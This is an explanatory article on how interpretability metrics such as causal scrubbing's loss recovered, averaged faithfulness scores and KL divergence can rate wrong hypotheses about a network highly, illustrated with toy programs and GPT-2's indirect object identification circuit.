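# How a wrong explanation of a neural network can recover most of its loss

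## What loss recovered measures, and what makes a hypothesis wrong

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the computation inside it. A network is made of layers, each of which takes numbers from earlier layers and computes new ones, called activations. The last layer's activations give the answer. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position. Researchers treat the network as a graph in which these components are the nodes and an edge joins two nodes when the output of one feeds into the other.

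*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph whose components and connections jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. A hypothesis may specify only a circuit, for example that five particular heads produce the behaviour and the rest do not matter. Usually it also specifies what each component does, for instance that a certain head checks whether the text opened a bracket earlier.

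Researchers have no known correct explanation of a trained network to check a hypothesis against, so they test the hypothesis by intervening on the network. To test whether a component is irrelevant to some behaviour, they replace its activation with something else, run the network, and measure how much of its performance remains. If the component is irrelevant, the replacement should not change the behaviour. A false explanation can pass this kind of test, sometimes with a perfect score.

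### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over the dataset, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another, randomly chosen input.

These test slightly different claims. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a post from December 2022, argues for resampling. When researchers say that a component "doesn't matter", they usually mean that the particular value it takes on a particular input has no bearing on the task. The network may still need the component, because later layers may depend on its activation having the usual size and spread. Resampling matches that meaning closely because it uses values the component really produces, in their usual proportions, and removes only their connection with the current input.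 A zero or an average may be a value that the rest of the network has never received.

Resampling is one use of activation patching, a more general operation in which the experimenter copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and records the change in the output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that older papers use other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. Some of those older papers patch in random noise instead of a real activation.

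Patching one component gives information about that component. A hypothesis usually covers many components and what each of them computes. A researcher who tests them one by one has to judge which patches to try and how to combine the results. Redwood's method was meant to remove the need for that judgement.

### Causal scrubbing on a small graph

To use causal scrubbing, a researcher supplies a graph of the network, a second, simpler graph of the proposed interpretation, and a list matching each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. The researcher may first redraw the network's graph by splitting or merging nodes, as long as the new graph gives the same output on every input in the dataset.

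*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, uses a toy example. Each input consists of three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and a true-or-false label. The network's components A, B and C read the numbers, and component D reads their outputs and gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A checks whether z1 is greater than 3, B checks whether z2 is greater than 3, and D answers "true" if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, C and z3 contribute nothing useful.

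The interpretation therefore assigns a value to A, B and D for every input. For example, the first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A has the value "true" on both. If the hypothesis is correct, A's activation on one input should work just as well on the other. B's values differ, since 6 is above 3 and 0 is not, so the hypothesis doesn't allow swapping B's activations between these inputs. It allows any swap at C.

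One round of scrubbing goes as follows (the particular numbers are only for illustration).

1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". Its label will serve to mark the final answer.
2. Begin at the output end, with D. On the reference input D should be "true", so draw another input on which D should be "true", say (8, 0, 4).
3. Go back one step, to the components that feed D, and match them to the new input. A should be "true" on (8, 0, 4), so draw an input that agrees, say (4, 9, 1). B should be "false", so draw, say, (7, 2, 5). For C draw anything, say (1, 1, 9).
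4. Go back again, to the numbers themselves. A supposedly uses only z1, so it gets the 4 from its own input while z2 and z3 come from some random input. B gets the 2 and, in the same way, random numbers for the rest.
5. Now run the network forwards. A, B and C compute their activations from this patchwork, D combines them, and the experimenter scores D's answer against the reference label.

If the hypothesis is right, A comes out "true", B "false" and D "true", and the answer is correct even though each component received a different input. If A also depends on z3, the random z3 will sometimes make A's output wrong, and the loss will rise. The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many rounds.

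The method simultaneously makes every swap that the hypothesis permits. A more detailed hypothesis is more likely to fail, because each added claim about what a component ignores permits more swaps. The hypothesis that everything matters permits no swaps, so it preserves the network's performance but explains nothing.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that the procedure uses the interpretation only to decide which inputs can replace which others. It never sets A's hypothesised value to "false" and checks that the network responds as the hypothesis predicts. Redwood Research concedes that the method tests a weaker claim than the one researchers have in mind. It tests that the inputs fall into the right groups at each node, a condition that is "not strong enough to eliminate all incorrect hypotheses".

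The method is also broad enough to include ordinary circuits, which don't specify what their components compute. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a circuit as a special case of a scrubbing hypothesis, in which components inside the circuit allow no swaps and those outside it all take their activations from one other input. Faithfulness scores for circuits are therefore closely related to the scrubbed loss, and many of the same things can go wrong with both.

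### From scrubbed loss to a percentage

A raw loss is hard to read, so Redwood rescales it:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − intact loss)

Loss recovered is measured on a scale where the intact network scores 100 percent and the baseline scores 0. Every other score depends on the choice of baseline, and Redwood's test on a small parenthesis checker shows how much.

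The checker is a three-layer transformer with two attention heads in each layer. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if every opening parenthesis has its own closing one later on. The researchers believed, based on earlier work, that the model ran two tests. The first checks whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds. The second checks whether the nesting depth ever drops below zero when the string is read from right to left. They assigned the tests to three particular heads, then specified how information reached those heads from the first layer. Testing the complete hypothesis mixes activations from as many as 51 different strings in a single run.

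On random strings, of which 26 percent are balanced, the intact network is almost never wrong, and its loss is 0.0003. This is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, so a wrong answer costs little if the network was unsure and a great deal if it was certain. For the baseline, the researchers shuffled the labels, marking the network's answer on one string against the correct answer for another. That gave a loss of 4.30. With the full hypothesis, the scrubbed loss was 1.22. Hence

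(4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) = 0.72

or 72 percent. Less detailed versions of the hypothesis scored between 84 and 93 percent.

It is natural to take this to mean that the hypothesis explains nearly three quarters of what the network does. But consider a program that ignores the string and always gives a 26 percent chance of balance. Its loss is

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

which is less than half the scrubbed loss. On Redwood's scale the program would score (4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or about 87 percent. It beats the hypothesis by fifteen points without looking at a single parenthesis.

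The oddity comes from the baseline. The network is extremely confident. After shuffling, it still gets 61 percent of the labels right by luck, but its loss on each of the other 39 percent averages about 11, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability far below one in ten thousand. Cautious guessing never produces losses that large. Zero loss recovered is therefore much worse than cautious guessing with no information, and any procedure that makes the network less confident can recover much of the loss for that reason alone.

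*Causal scrubbing* acknowledges in its appendix that the shuffled loss is higher than the loss of a calibrated guess, but defends using it as the baseline. The aim is to explain why the network makes its particular guesses, including how confident they are. Someone with no idea how the network works could propose only that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and the loss under that hypothesis is exactly the shuffled loss.

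Someone on Redwood's side first drew attention to the constant guess, in a comment on the results, but argued that the 72 percent still means something. Scrubbing swaps in real activations, so the scrubbed network stays as confident as the original and incurs a large loss on every mistake. The commenter expected that fitting a simple correction to the outputs to reduce their confidence would make them do much better than the constant guess. The comment gave no measurement of this, but the accuracy figures lend it some support. The scrubbed network classifies 82 percent of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74 percent, so the network does keep some information about the string. A colleague was not persuaded and replied that nobody else should be expected to care about numbers worse than a constant without a very thorough justification.

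Both have a point, I think it is fair to say of the exchange, though they bear on different things.

The reply shows that the hypothesis captures something real, but not that it explains 72 percent of the network's behaviour. If the baseline is the constant guess, which is a reasonable choice, the same scrubbed loss gives a loss recovered of (0.573 − 1.22) / (0.573 − 0.0003), or minus 113 percent.

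The percentage of loss recovered can go above 100 or below zero, because the scrubbed loss can fall outside the two losses that define the scale. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges this and describes the percentage as "not very meaningful as a fraction". *Causal scrubbing* uses it as an aid to comparing losses, and it works for comparing two hypotheses about the same network, on the same data and with the same baseline. Comparisons between papers are riskier because the baselines may differ. Barez and colleagues use a formula of the same form, but their baseline is the loss after zero ablation, mean ablation or the insertion of random noise. They also warn that their measure can take arbitrary values.

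### Four ways to be wrong

A hypothesis can name the wrong components. It can also name the right component but the wrong feature, as when a head responds to one property of the input and the researcher thinks it responds to another. It can describe an algorithm that reaches the network's answers by steps the network does not take, or it can leave parts out.

These mistakes change the loss recovered by different amounts. Suppose the toy network really does answer "true" when z1 or z2 is above 3, and all three numbers are random digits from 0 to 9. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, the intact loss is 0 and the shuffled baseline is 26.9 percent. We can then work out the scores with simple arithmetic.

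| Hypothesis | Mistake | Wrong answers after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tests z1 > 3, B tests z2 > 3, D answers "true" if either succeeds | None | 0% | 100% |
| As above, but C does A's job and A is irrelevant | Wrong component | 19.2% | 29% |
| As above, but A tests z1 > 4 | Wrong feature | 6.4% | 76% |
| The network as a whole finds the larger of z1 and z2 and compares it with 3 | Wrong algorithm | 0% | 100% |
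| Only A matters, and B is irrelevant | Missing part | 19.2% | 29% |

The hypothesis scores 76 percent because its error changes few answers. Its threshold is one digit too high, so it groups 4 with 0, 1, 2 and 3. This does harm only when z1 is at most 4 and z2 is at most 3, which covers a fifth of all inputs. Within that fifth, the label is "true" one time in five (when z1 is 4). The scrubbed network also answers "true" one time in five, but not always on the same inputs. It therefore disagrees with the label on 32 percent of that fifth, or 6.4 percent of all inputs. In a dataset with no 4s, the wrong threshold would permit the same swaps as the right one and would score 100 percent.

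A hypothesis that credits C with A's work scores 29 percent, and so does one that leaves out B, because in each case one of the two useful tests runs on a random number. The score shows that something is wrong, but not what. Wrong components also don't always lower the score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and looks for pairs in which the circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour less well gets the higher faithfulness score. According to the paper, a circuit can score higher because its computation happens to suit the replacement activations, and not because the network uses it in normal operation. Leaving out a part can even raise the score if that part was working against the correct answer.

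The hypothesis describes the wrong algorithm but gets a perfect score because it treats the network as a single block. The network never computes which number is larger, but "the larger of the two is above 3" is true of the same inputs as "at least one of them is above 3". The hypothesis makes no claims about the inside of the block, so there is nothing inside it to swap. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a March 2023 study that tested the method on artificial graphs with known answers, gives sorting as an example. Quicksort and mergesort are different procedures that produce the same sorted list, so a hypothesis with a single node for "sorts the list" fits either. A researcher who broke quicksort into steps and matched each step to a part of a network that was actually running mergesort could expect the score to fall.

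### Scrubbing as a prediction

In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris, one of the eight researchers behind causal scrubbing, said he regretted having presented the method as a test of hypotheses. He now preferred to say that it derives an aggressive prediction from a hypothesis, which is that making all of the swaps at once will not change the average output. The experiment then tests whether the prediction is true.

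False positives occur because false hypotheses can make true predictions. The toy hypothesis about the larger number describes the steps incorrectly, but its prediction is exactly right. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis that produced it, but a successful one does not rule out other hypotheses that predict the same thing.

For the same reason, Shlegeris was unsympathetic to the complaint that scrubbing is too strict. If someone claims that a network has a certain internal structure, but swaps that should be harmless under that structure hurt the network's performance, he did not see how the claim could be true.

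Taken strictly, that argument would rule out nearly every hypothesis tested on a real network, including the one about the parenthesis checker, since none of them scored 100 percent. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour. In practice researchers accept partial success. Redwood Research admits that this is inconsistent, because the method allows a swap only where two inputs match exactly under the hypothesis, yet its users accept hypotheses that preserve performance only roughly. Shlegeris left open how bad a middling score is. A hypothesis that scores 76 percent may have a threshold that is off by one digit, or it may be wrong in a way that matters much more on other data.

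The prediction also concerns only the average loss over the whole dataset, so it can be correct even when the swaps change the network's answer on a large share of inputs.

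## Errors that cancel in the average loss

Swapping in an activation from another input can improve a network's output, because it may push a wrong answer towards the right one. A false hypothesis can therefore permit swaps that raise the loss on some inputs and lower it by the same amount on others, leaving the average loss unchanged.

Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues called this cancellation and built two examples of it for *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. Causal scrubbing worked well in their first test, which used a program that added four digits in a fixed order. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The true order gave a scrubbed loss of zero, as did the order with the first two digits swapped, since their sum is the same either way. The loss rose as the hypotheses got more of the intermediate sums wrong. That program always gave the right answer,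 but the programs in the two cancellation examples make mistakes.

### A sum that is always 2 too high

Each input is a list of four numbers. The first three are random digits from 0 to 9, and the last is either +1 or −1 with equal chance. The correct label is the sum of all four. The program computes this sum and then adds 2, so its answer is always 2 too high. The loss is the absolute error, so the intact program has a loss of 2.0.

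The false hypothesis is that the program uses only the first three numbers and the last is irrelevant. Scrubbing therefore replaces the last number with one from another random list.

For the list (4, 7, 2, +1), the correct sum is 14 and the program answers 16. If the replacement is −1, the program computes 4 + 7 + 2 − 1 + 2 = 14, which is correct because the swap subtracts the 2 that the program wrongly adds. For (4, 7, 2, −1), the correct sum is 12. If the replacement is +1, the program answers 16 and its error doubles to 4. In the other half of cases, the replacement equals the original and the error stays at 2.

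| Last number | Replacement | Probability | Absolute error | Squared error | Distance from the program's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 1/4 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Either | Same as original | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average after scrubbing | | | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Intact program | | | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The scrubbed loss is ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 2.0, the same as the intact loss. Shuffling the labels gives a baseline of 6.0, so

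loss recovered = (6.0 − 2.0) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 100 percent

Yet the program does use the last number. Flipping it moves the answer by 2 every time.

The last two columns of the table both show the mistake. The average squared error rises from 4 to 6, because the error that grew adds 12 to the total and the error that vanished removes only 4. The scrubbed answers also differ from the program's answers by 1 on average, and this difference would be 0 if the hypothesis were true.

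The choice of loss function protects against this error less than this suggests. With squared error, the shuffled baseline is 55.5 (twice the variance of the correct sums, plus the square of the offset), and loss recovered is (55.5 − 6) / (55.5 − 4), or 96 percent. The score is this high because the last number contributes little to the variation in the sum. Most researchers would accept that score, even though the hypothesis omits one of the program's four inputs.

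### Why inaccurate models leave more room

Suppose that the program adds some other offset c, between 0 and 2. The intact loss is then c, and the scrubbed loss is

¼(2 − c) + ¼(2 + c) + ½c = 1 + c/2

Scrubbing under the false hypothesis therefore raises the loss by 1 − c/2, which is 1 with no offset, 0.5 with an offset of 1, and 0 with an offset of 2. The swaps change the program's answers by the same amount in all three cases, so the loss reflects less of that change as the program gets worse.

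This holds more generally for any loss that can't go below zero. A swap can improve the result on an input by at most the loss the model already had there, so the average improvement over the dataset can't exceed the model's average loss. Any average harm beyond that must raise the average loss. Redwood's parenthesis checker had an intact loss of 0.0003, so cancellation could hide almost no harm. In ordinary text, several words could often come next, so even a very good language model has a substantial loss, and improvements can offset far more harm. Scheurer and colleagues advise particular caution with models that generalise poorly.

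Their other example is an extreme case, a program that does no better than chance. The label is the XOR of two input bits (1 if exactly one of them is 1). The program returns the first bit, so it is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and randomises the first, which is the only one the program reads. The output is now random, so the program is right half the time on every input. Its average error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing (0.51 after scrubbing in the experiment, because of sampling noise).

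Scheurer and colleagues describe this as 100 percent recovery, but shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero and the percentage is undefined. The raw losses still match, even though the hypothesis is wrong about the only thing the program does.

### Looking at one input at a time

As a remedy, Scheurer and colleagues propose looking at the loss on individual inputs. In the sum example, the program's loss is 2 on every list. After scrubbing, it is 0 on some runs and 4 on others, which no true hypothesis could produce. Researchers at Redwood told them that Redwood had also begun checking individual losses. The average remains in use partly because it gives someone who revises a hypothesis many times a single number to compare.

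One number can still do the job if the subtraction comes before the averaging. A commenter on the post suggested replacing

|average scrubbed loss − average intact loss|

with

average of |scrubbed loss − intact loss|

In the sum example, the first expression gives 0 and the second gives 1. Comparing only the overall distribution of losses is a weaker test. It would detect the error in the sum example but miss the one in the XOR example, where half the losses are 0 and half are 1 both before and after scrubbing.

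The same problem occurs with explanations of a real language model, GPT-2. Researchers have studied how it completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They measure the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The researchers who first described the circuit for this task reported that it recovered 87 percent of the model's average logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the circuit fits the model on average but fits many individual prompts badly. The percentage recovered varied by as much as 50 points across the middle half of the prompts, and it reached tens of thousands of percent on a few. A logit difference has no upper limit, so prompts where the circuit overshoots can offset prompts where it falls short, even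 if the model gets every answer right. The paper recommends reporting the worst case as well as the average. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also cautions that an overall faithfulness score can hide failures on individual inputs.

Averaging the percentages for single prompts can be misleading, however. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.7 / 2.05, or 83 percent. But the percentages for the two prompts are 75 and 400, which average to 238. The second prompt dominates that average because the model barely preferred either name, even though the circuit was off by only 0.3 there and by 1 on the first prompt. On the real task, too, averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score than taking the percentage of the averages.

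Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the variation between prompts is "largely benign" for this reason. They measured how far each prompt's ratio lay from 1 in GPT-2 and another small model. For one prompt, the distance was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges but rose to about 80 when they allowed more edges, which should have improved the circuit. Scores still varied greatly when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. The worst scores came mostly from prompts on which the full model showed almost no preference, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

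This easily explains a score of tens of thousands of percent, but it is less clear that it explains a spread of 50 points across the middle half of the prompts. It is safer to compare the circuit and the model on each prompt by their difference in the original units, without the division.

### Should the test compare losses or outputs?

Comparing losses on individual inputs still misses some changes. An answer 2 too high and an answer 2 too low have the same absolute error, so a swap that turns one into the other doesn't change the loss on that input. Several commenters on the causal scrubbing posts therefore asked why the method uses labels at all. They argued that if the hypothesis is about how the network computes its output, the test should compare the scrubbed output with the original output on the same input.

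In one example, a network has learned to output sin(x), and a researcher tests it on unusual data where every label is 0. The researcher finds a hypothesis that recovers 100 percent of the loss, but the scrubbed network computes cos(x). Over a full cycle, both functions have a mean squared error of 0.5 against the labels, so the average loss is the same even though the mean squared distance between the functions is 1.

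For networks that output probabilities, the critics' usual suggestion is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original network gives each possible answer w the probability p(w) and the scrubbed network gives it q(w), then

KL = Σ p(w) ln( p(w) / q(w) )

The KL divergence between the original and scrubbed networks' probabilities is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. For example, the original network might give the correct answer, "yes", a probability of 0.8 on one yes-or-no question and 0.4 on another. If scrubbing swaps these probabilities, the average log loss stays at 0.57. But the KL divergence is 0.33 on one question and 0.38 on the other, so its average is 0.36 rather than zero.

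Scheurer and colleagues welcomed the suggestion but thought errors might still cancel, because they blamed the averaging more than the particular measure. The critics were right on this point. KL divergence is never negative, so a difference on one input can't offset a difference on another. But averaging can still make a large discrepancy on a few inputs look small.

Redwood Research had considered comparing whole distributions but preferred the average loss. Causal scrubbing is meant to explain an average, such as why a model gets a low loss on a certain dataset. Redwood objects to anything stricter mainly because of noise. A network with random, untrained weights produces varied outputs while doing "nothing interesting", and an explanation that matched all of them would have to account for every random detail of the weights.

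Trained networks have a version of this problem. A neuron may represent two unrelated features at once, and each then slightly disturbs the signal for the other. Redwood splits the neuron's output into a useful part for each feature and an interference term, and treats the interference as unexplained. Scrubbing then replaces each input's interference with interference from random other inputs. This moves the errors to inputs that didn't originally have them, but by design they cancel in the average, so the loss stays about the same. A measure based on outputs would penalise the hypothesis for not reproducing each error on its original input. A defender of the average loss thought this unreasonable, because knowing where random errors fall doesn't help anyone predict how the model will do on new data.

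The critics replied that a hypothesis should be penalised for what it omits. If a researcher says that part of a network computes f, and it actually computes f plus a small amount of something else, the hypothesis is wrong. Without a penalty, researchers could propose almost anything and dismiss the discrepancies as noise. The critics also disputed that what the hypothesis omits is irrelevant to new data. A heuristic that makes no net difference on one dataset may be essential on another, and a memorised fragment that is harmless on the first may ruin performance on the second.

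The sum example supports them. If every correct label were 2 higher and the program and lists stayed the same, the program would be perfect, and the hypothesis that ignores the last number would raise its loss from 0 to 1. Yet the same hypothesis recovered 100 percent of the loss on the original labels. This is an awkward case for the average loss because Redwood's side wants explanations partly to predict performance on new data.

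Redwood's treatment of noise requires the error to be unstructured. If the network had some way of compensating for the interference, scrubbing would disrupt that compensation and the loss would rise. This check can find structure, but only if it affects the average loss. Calling something noise is also a claim about the network, and comparing outputs at least shows how much a hypothesis treats as noise.

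One of the method's authors replied to the sine example that researchers can choose which quantity to explain. If they want to know why the network outputs sin(x), they can score an explanation by its distance from sin(x). If they score it against labels of 0, they are asking why the network does as badly as it does, and cos(x) does equally badly. This is correct, but the critic answered that with a real network nobody knows in advance that the function is a sine. But researchers can always compare an explanation with the network's own outputs, which doesn't require labels.

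Some later work has adopted the critics' kind of measure. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into small components and looks for those that matter on each input. Training penalizes the KL divergence between the original output and the output after ablating the rest, both for random ablations and for ones chosen to do the most damage. Wu and colleagues ran into a practical problem with KL divergence. Computers round very small probabilities down to zero, and the divergence is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to any outcome that the first considers possible.

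A smaller divergence does not always mean a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compared circuits in pairs and found that, in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, the circuit with the lower average KL divergence matched the model's answers on new prompts less often. The percentage depended on which of four automated search methods had found the circuits. Some disagreement between the two measures is expected, because a tiny shift in probability can change the answer when two candidates are nearly tied, while a larger shift may leave it unchanged when one candidate is well ahead.

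A reply to the sine example pointed out that a circuit can match the network's output exactly on every input and still be incomplete. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a hypothesis with only one sin(x) has an output distance of zero but leaves out two of the three components.

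## Components whose removal lowers the loss, and scores above 100 percent

Trained networks contain components that make the correct answer less likely on the inputs a researcher is studying, so ablating them improves performance on those inputs. These inhibitory components cancel part of what other components contribute, as −sin(x) does in sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). It is not obvious why training would produce them, but they usually help on other inputs.

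### A heuristic and its brake

According to Redwood Research, removing a component can lower the loss if that component suppresses a heuristic. A network may rely on a heuristic that is often right but sometimes wrong, and use other components to suppress it. On inputs where the heuristic is right, suppressing it only raises the loss.

Suppose a language model must choose between two possible next words, one of which has already appeared in the text. Its heuristic is to repeat that word, which is correct nine times in ten. The heuristic alone puts the repeated word ahead by 5 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), giving it a probability of 0.993. An inhibitory head cuts the lead to 2 logits, giving a probability of 0.881, which is much closer to the true frequency of 0.9.

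| Inputs | Log loss with the brake | Log loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating is right (90%) | 0.127 | 0.007 |
| Repeating is wrong (10%) | 2.127 | 5.007 |
| All | 0.327 | 0.507 |

Suppose someone wrongly hypothesizes that the heuristic alone determines the output and the brake is irrelevant. If the baseline is an even guess between the two words, with a loss of 0.693, the hypothesis recovers (0.693 − 0.507) / (0.693 − 0.327), or 51 percent of the loss on all inputs. On the inputs where repeating is right, it recovers (0.693 − 0.007) / (0.693 − 0.127), or 121 percent.

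Researchers who want to explain a behaviour tend to collect inputs on which the model shows it successfully. If the behaviour rests on a heuristic, a component that suppresses the heuristic only raises the loss on those inputs.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known case comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like those about John and Mary, in which "John" occurs twice and the answer is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

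A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attribute roughly this procedure to a circuit of 26 heads.

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each word to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
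| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are ablated |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names. Doing this to head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference. These three heads are the name movers. Doing it to head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference, so those two heads normally push the output away from the right answer.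 They then used the same kind of patching to find which earlier heads the name movers depend on, and repeated this back towards the input.

To test whether the name movers copy names, each head's output was calculated as if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five words the head promoted most more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead suppress the name they attend to. With the sign of their output flipped, they passed the same test 98 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an average head.

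Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. They could hardly test this on their own sentences, because the model almost never prefers the wrong name on them.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. In one of its examples, "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head suppresses predictions of repeated words in general, including correct ones.

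McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 percent of predictions that the head affected most, and 80 percent of the sample fitted the description. The model's weights imply that, for 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a word, that word is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When the researchers ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9 percent of its effect remained. On this scale, 0 percent means that the model's output changes as much as it does when the head's direct contribution is replaced by its average. The researchers do not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

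This explains the head's behaviour on IOI without a rule about names. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so the negative heads suppress it, but not enough to change the model's first choice. The right answer in every IOI example repeats a name from earlier in the sentence, so the dataset contains only cases where copying is correct. On web text as a whole, the head lowers the model's loss.

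It is less certain why training produces such heads. Head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, while most heads make it more overconfident. This fits the hedging explanation, but it also fits the idea that later heads correct early heads that copy too readily. McDougall and colleagues do not choose between the two. The choice matters little for scoring a circuit, because under both explanations the negative heads are a working part of the model, and a description of how it handles IOI sentences is incomplete without them.

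### What a score above 100 percent means

Suppose three heads contribute +3, +1 and −1 to a logit difference of 3, and an ablated head contributes nothing. A circuit's score is the sum of its heads' contributions divided by 3.

| Heads in the circuit | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +3, +1, −1 | 3 | 100% |
| +3 | 3 | 100% |
| +3, +1 | 4 | 133% |
| +3, −1 | 2 | 67% |

A circuit with only the largest head scores 100 percent while missing two real parts, the +1 head and the −1 head. Adding either one alone makes the circuit more complete but moves the score away from 100 percent. Adding both returns the score to 100 percent.

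The arithmetic behind the table is

score = 1 − (sum of the omitted contributions) / (the network's total)

A score of 100 percent means that the omitted contributions add up to zero, either because they are all zero or because they cancel. A score above 100 percent means that their sum is negative, so the circuit must have left out something that reduces support for the answer. A score of 67 percent means that the omitted parts help on balance, though some of them may still reduce that support.

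In real networks, later heads read the output of earlier ones, so the effects of components don't simply add up, but the main point still holds. If ablating everything outside the circuit improves performance by a third, then either something outside the circuit matters or the ablation itself is adding something, as the hash-guessing game in a later section illustrates. Either way, the hypothesis made a wrong prediction, and a circuit that scores 133 percent is as far from matching the network's behaviour as one that scores 67 percent.

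With all 26 heads, the IOI circuit has a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which gives the 87 percent reported earlier. Removing the two negative heads raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, or 114 percent of the model's. Someone who treated the score as a grade, with higher being better, would therefore prefer the circuit without these heads, even though they are among the model's most influential.

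Leaving out a component that suppresses a heuristic can also hide other omissions, as Redwood Research points out. The heuristic then appears to contribute more than it does, and the surplus compensates for other missing components. Something like this may have happened in a comparison circuit that Wang and colleagues built. It had 13 heads, including the name movers but not the negative or backup heads, and it had fewer of the heads that detect duplicates than the full circuit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit, with twice as many heads, was off by 0.46.

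Comparing outputs one input at a time, as critics of the average loss proposed, would show that something is missing from the circuit that scores 133 percent, which lacks the −1 head. The circuit with only the +3 head would still pass if the missing +1 and −1 heads cancel on every input. Such cancellation occurs in the sine example, which one of the causal scrubbing researchers compared to the name movers and their backups.

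If two parts of a network cancel on every possible input, you can predict its outputs without knowing about them, but you need to know about them if you want to change the network. For example, removing the negative term from sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) doubles the output, which you couldn't predict from the one-term explanation, sin(x). Also, as the critics of the average loss argued, parts that cancel on one dataset may not cancel on another.

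### The completeness test

Wang and colleagues knew that matching the model's performance was not enough. They give the example of a model with two identical subcircuits, each able to do the task alone. A hypothesis that names only one matches the model's performance perfectly but omits the other.

Their remedy is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and see whether they still agree. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit and K for any set of heads in the circuit. Then

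incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

should be small for every choice of K. In the illustration, let K be the whole of the named subcircuit. The circuit is left with nothing and fails, while the model carries on with the other subcircuit, so the gap is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues instead drew random sets, removed one class of heads at a time, and ran a greedy search that added heads to K one by one to try to maximize the gap. For the full circuit, the gap stayed small on the random sets and the classes. The 13-head circuit did clearly worse on these, even though it had matched the model more closely when nothing was removed. The greedy search, however, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09 in the full circuit, 87 percent of the model's original logit difference, and the 13-head circuit did about equally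 badly.

So the circuit is incomplete, but the test reveals little about what is missing. The greedy search found sets that mix heads from several classes, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and the researchers could not interpret most of these sets.

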